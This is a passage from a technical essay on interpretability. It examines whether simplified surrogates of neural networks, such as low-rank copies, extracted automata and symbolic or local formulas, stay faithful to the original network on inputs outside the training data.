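Friedman and colleagues recorded these vectors on 1,000 training strings and simplified them, either by projecting them onto a few main directions or by replacing each with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres. A copy that kept only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy often made different predictions. At depths of 11 and 12,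 a copy with eight directions failed in cases that the original handled correctly. Anyone who studied the copies would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Their analysis suggests that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings.

A third simplification, which used no data, made each position read only from its best match. This copy was faithful on unfamiliar patterns, but on deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the original, so it erred in the opposite direction. A surrogate can therefore pass one test on shifted inputs and fail another.

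The same gap appeared in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of Java code. Copies with fewer directions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java caused no visible gap. In the worst case, simplifying a part of one network that helps repeat names from earlier in the code reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

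Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time. But their warning applies quite directly to the formulas for Qwen's layers, because Tan and colleagues also projected each layer's vectors onto a few directions they chose from sample text. Tan and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so the results do not show how well the formulas would work on code or in another language.

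### One training record, several rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The strings to accept were all properly nested, and the strings to reject all had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on ordinary test strings, so the formula "the counts are equal" would have agreed almost perfectly with each network there.

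The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, such as ))((. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. A third group accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. Those networks could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar inputs. Fitting a surrogate to familiar strings would not favor including the rule.

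Internal evidence helped predict how networks would handle the new strings when outputs could not. Some parts of the attention mechanism responded to nesting errors in ordinary strings, and networks with such parts usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But interventions showed that some of these parts worked against the rule. The effect of disabling a part on ordinary strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on the new strings. Some circuits in the XOR experiments still matched their teacher far from the data, but interchange interventions on familiar inputs are not enough to establish that a surrogate's steps match the teacher's elsewhere.

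### Searching for disagreements

Random testing rarely finds the inputs on which a good surrogate is wrong. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) search for these inputs deliberately in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their teacher is a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings, and their surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol.

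L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds the automaton by running chosen strings through the network. It puts two prefixes in different states if adding the same ending to both makes the network accept one and reject the other. For balanced parentheses, adding ")" to the empty string gives ")", which a correct network rejects, while adding it to "(" gives "()", which the network accepts. The empty string and "(" therefore need separate states. L* records the network's answers in a table, and when the table has no gaps or contradictions left, it proposes the smallest automaton that fits them.

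The difficult step is checking the automaton against the network on all possible strings. Weiss and colleagues make a second, rougher model by dividing the network's state vectors into regions, and explore both models in parallel. Suppose two strings reach the same region but different states of the automaton. Since the automaton is as small as possible, it accepts some continuation from one of those states and rejects it from the other. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network and the automaton disagree on either string, L* uses that string as a counterexample to improve the automaton. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

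Two networks learned to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, and both were 100% accurate on about 44,600 training strings. Within 400 seconds, directed search produced automata that handled nesting up to eight deep, while random sampling reached a depth of only two for one network and three for the other. A random six-symbol string from this alphabet has about a 1 in 482 million chance of being ((())), but the directed search found that string in about two seconds.

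The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found neither string in 400 seconds. An automaton for correct email addresses would have matched the network on all 2,000 test strings despite misdescribing it.

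The automaton's states also give some information about the network's steps. If the same continuation produces different network outputs after two beginnings, the network's state vectors after those beginnings must differ, because the vector and the continuation together determine what the network does next. The vectors may also differ after beginnings that the automaton treats alike.

The method can fail when the automaton and the rough model agree but are both wrong about the network. Complicated networks also produce many counterexamples and increasingly large automata. For the email network, the automaton had reached 134 states when time ran out, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing.

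A similar search would also work for formulas. Symbolic regression already produces several candidates, so a researcher could find the input where two good ones differ most and run the teacher on it. Between −3 and 3, the sine and the cubic differ most at the two ends, by 1.64. Running the teacher at either end would rule out at least one of them, and perhaps both.

### The cost of a wider sample

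The simplest remedy is to record the component's outputs over a wider range of inputs, but a short formula then has to cover more behavior. If we fit ax + bx³ to the sine between −3 and 3 instead of using x − x³/6, the error at x = 3 falls from 1.64 to 0.17, but the largest error between −1 and 1 rises from 0.008 to about 0.07. The wider fit is the worse choice if the component almost always receives inputs between −1 and 1.

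The extra data may also be of little value, because a network's outputs far from its training data can depend on its random starting weights, and a formula that fits those outputs has to reproduce the effects of that randomness. Friedman and colleagues expect that including unfamiliar inputs in the sample would make some of their simplified copies more faithful. But they warn that even then, the simplification can drop a feature that matters for generalization because it varies too little.

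### Local formulas

Another approach gives up on a single formula for all inputs. SLIME, a method by Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani that SymTorch includes, fits a formula s to a network f around one chosen input x*. It minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − s(z))² + M·Σ (f(z) − s(z))²

The first sum runs over random points near x*, with weights π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) that fall with distance. The second sum runs over the real data points nearest x*, and M sets how much they contribute. LIME, the older method, fits a linear formula instead.

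Tan and colleagues compared SLIME and LIME on MLPs for eight datasets, at five inputs each, using fresh points from the same neighborhoods. On the two datasets with numerical outputs, SLIME had the higher weighted R² at all ten inputs, and LIME scored as low as −74. A linear formula fitted to the right neighborhood should do at least about as well as a constant, so LIME's default settings probably fitted a different region, and the comparison overstates SLIME's advantage.

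SLIME's own scores ranged from −0.74 to 0.81, and at four of the ten inputs the formula did worse than a constant. In one case from census data, the formula nearly matched the network's probabilities at the chosen input but agreed with its decisions on only 32% of the surrounding neighborhood, by weight. A local formula therefore needs to be tested across its whole neighborhood. It also gives no information about other regions, and a network may need very many such formulas.

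### Stating the range

Every formula could come with the range of inputs on which it has been compared with the teacher. Alves and Vicente give this range for their language model's edge functions, which they evaluate on each learned grid plus a margin of 5%. Li and colleagues compare such limits to the tolerances that engineers specify for instruments.

Stating the input range is easy when there is one input. With several inputs, giving a separate range for each can be misleading. If x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1 but are always equal in the recorded data, x₁² and x₁·x₂ fit that data equally well. At the point (1, 0), which lies within both stated ranges, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0. A researcher would have to describe which combinations of values occur, which is much harder with 32 inputs.

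A program can also enforce the range. *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) searches for the input that gives a KAN's highest or lowest output, and keeps the input to every edge function within the range set during training. Without this limit, the search might choose a point only because the splines are zero there. The limit also prevents the search from finding any better solution outside the range.

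Much of this testing is arguably unnecessary, because a network's behavior on impossible inputs has no consequences. A force law, for example, does not have to be right for negative distances. Friedman and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they tested only inputs on which a model could be expected to generalize to some extent. *Position* (2026) similarly recommends shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Such tests are more informative about a surrogate than tests on random noise.

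The objection holds only if the inputs are impossible, and their absence from a dataset is weak evidence of that. Anyone could type "25.net", but no test string had exposed the email network's mistake on it. The range of possible values inside a network can also change. A neuron that has received only zeros and ones may receive other values once someone fine-tunes an earlier layer or replaces it with a formula.
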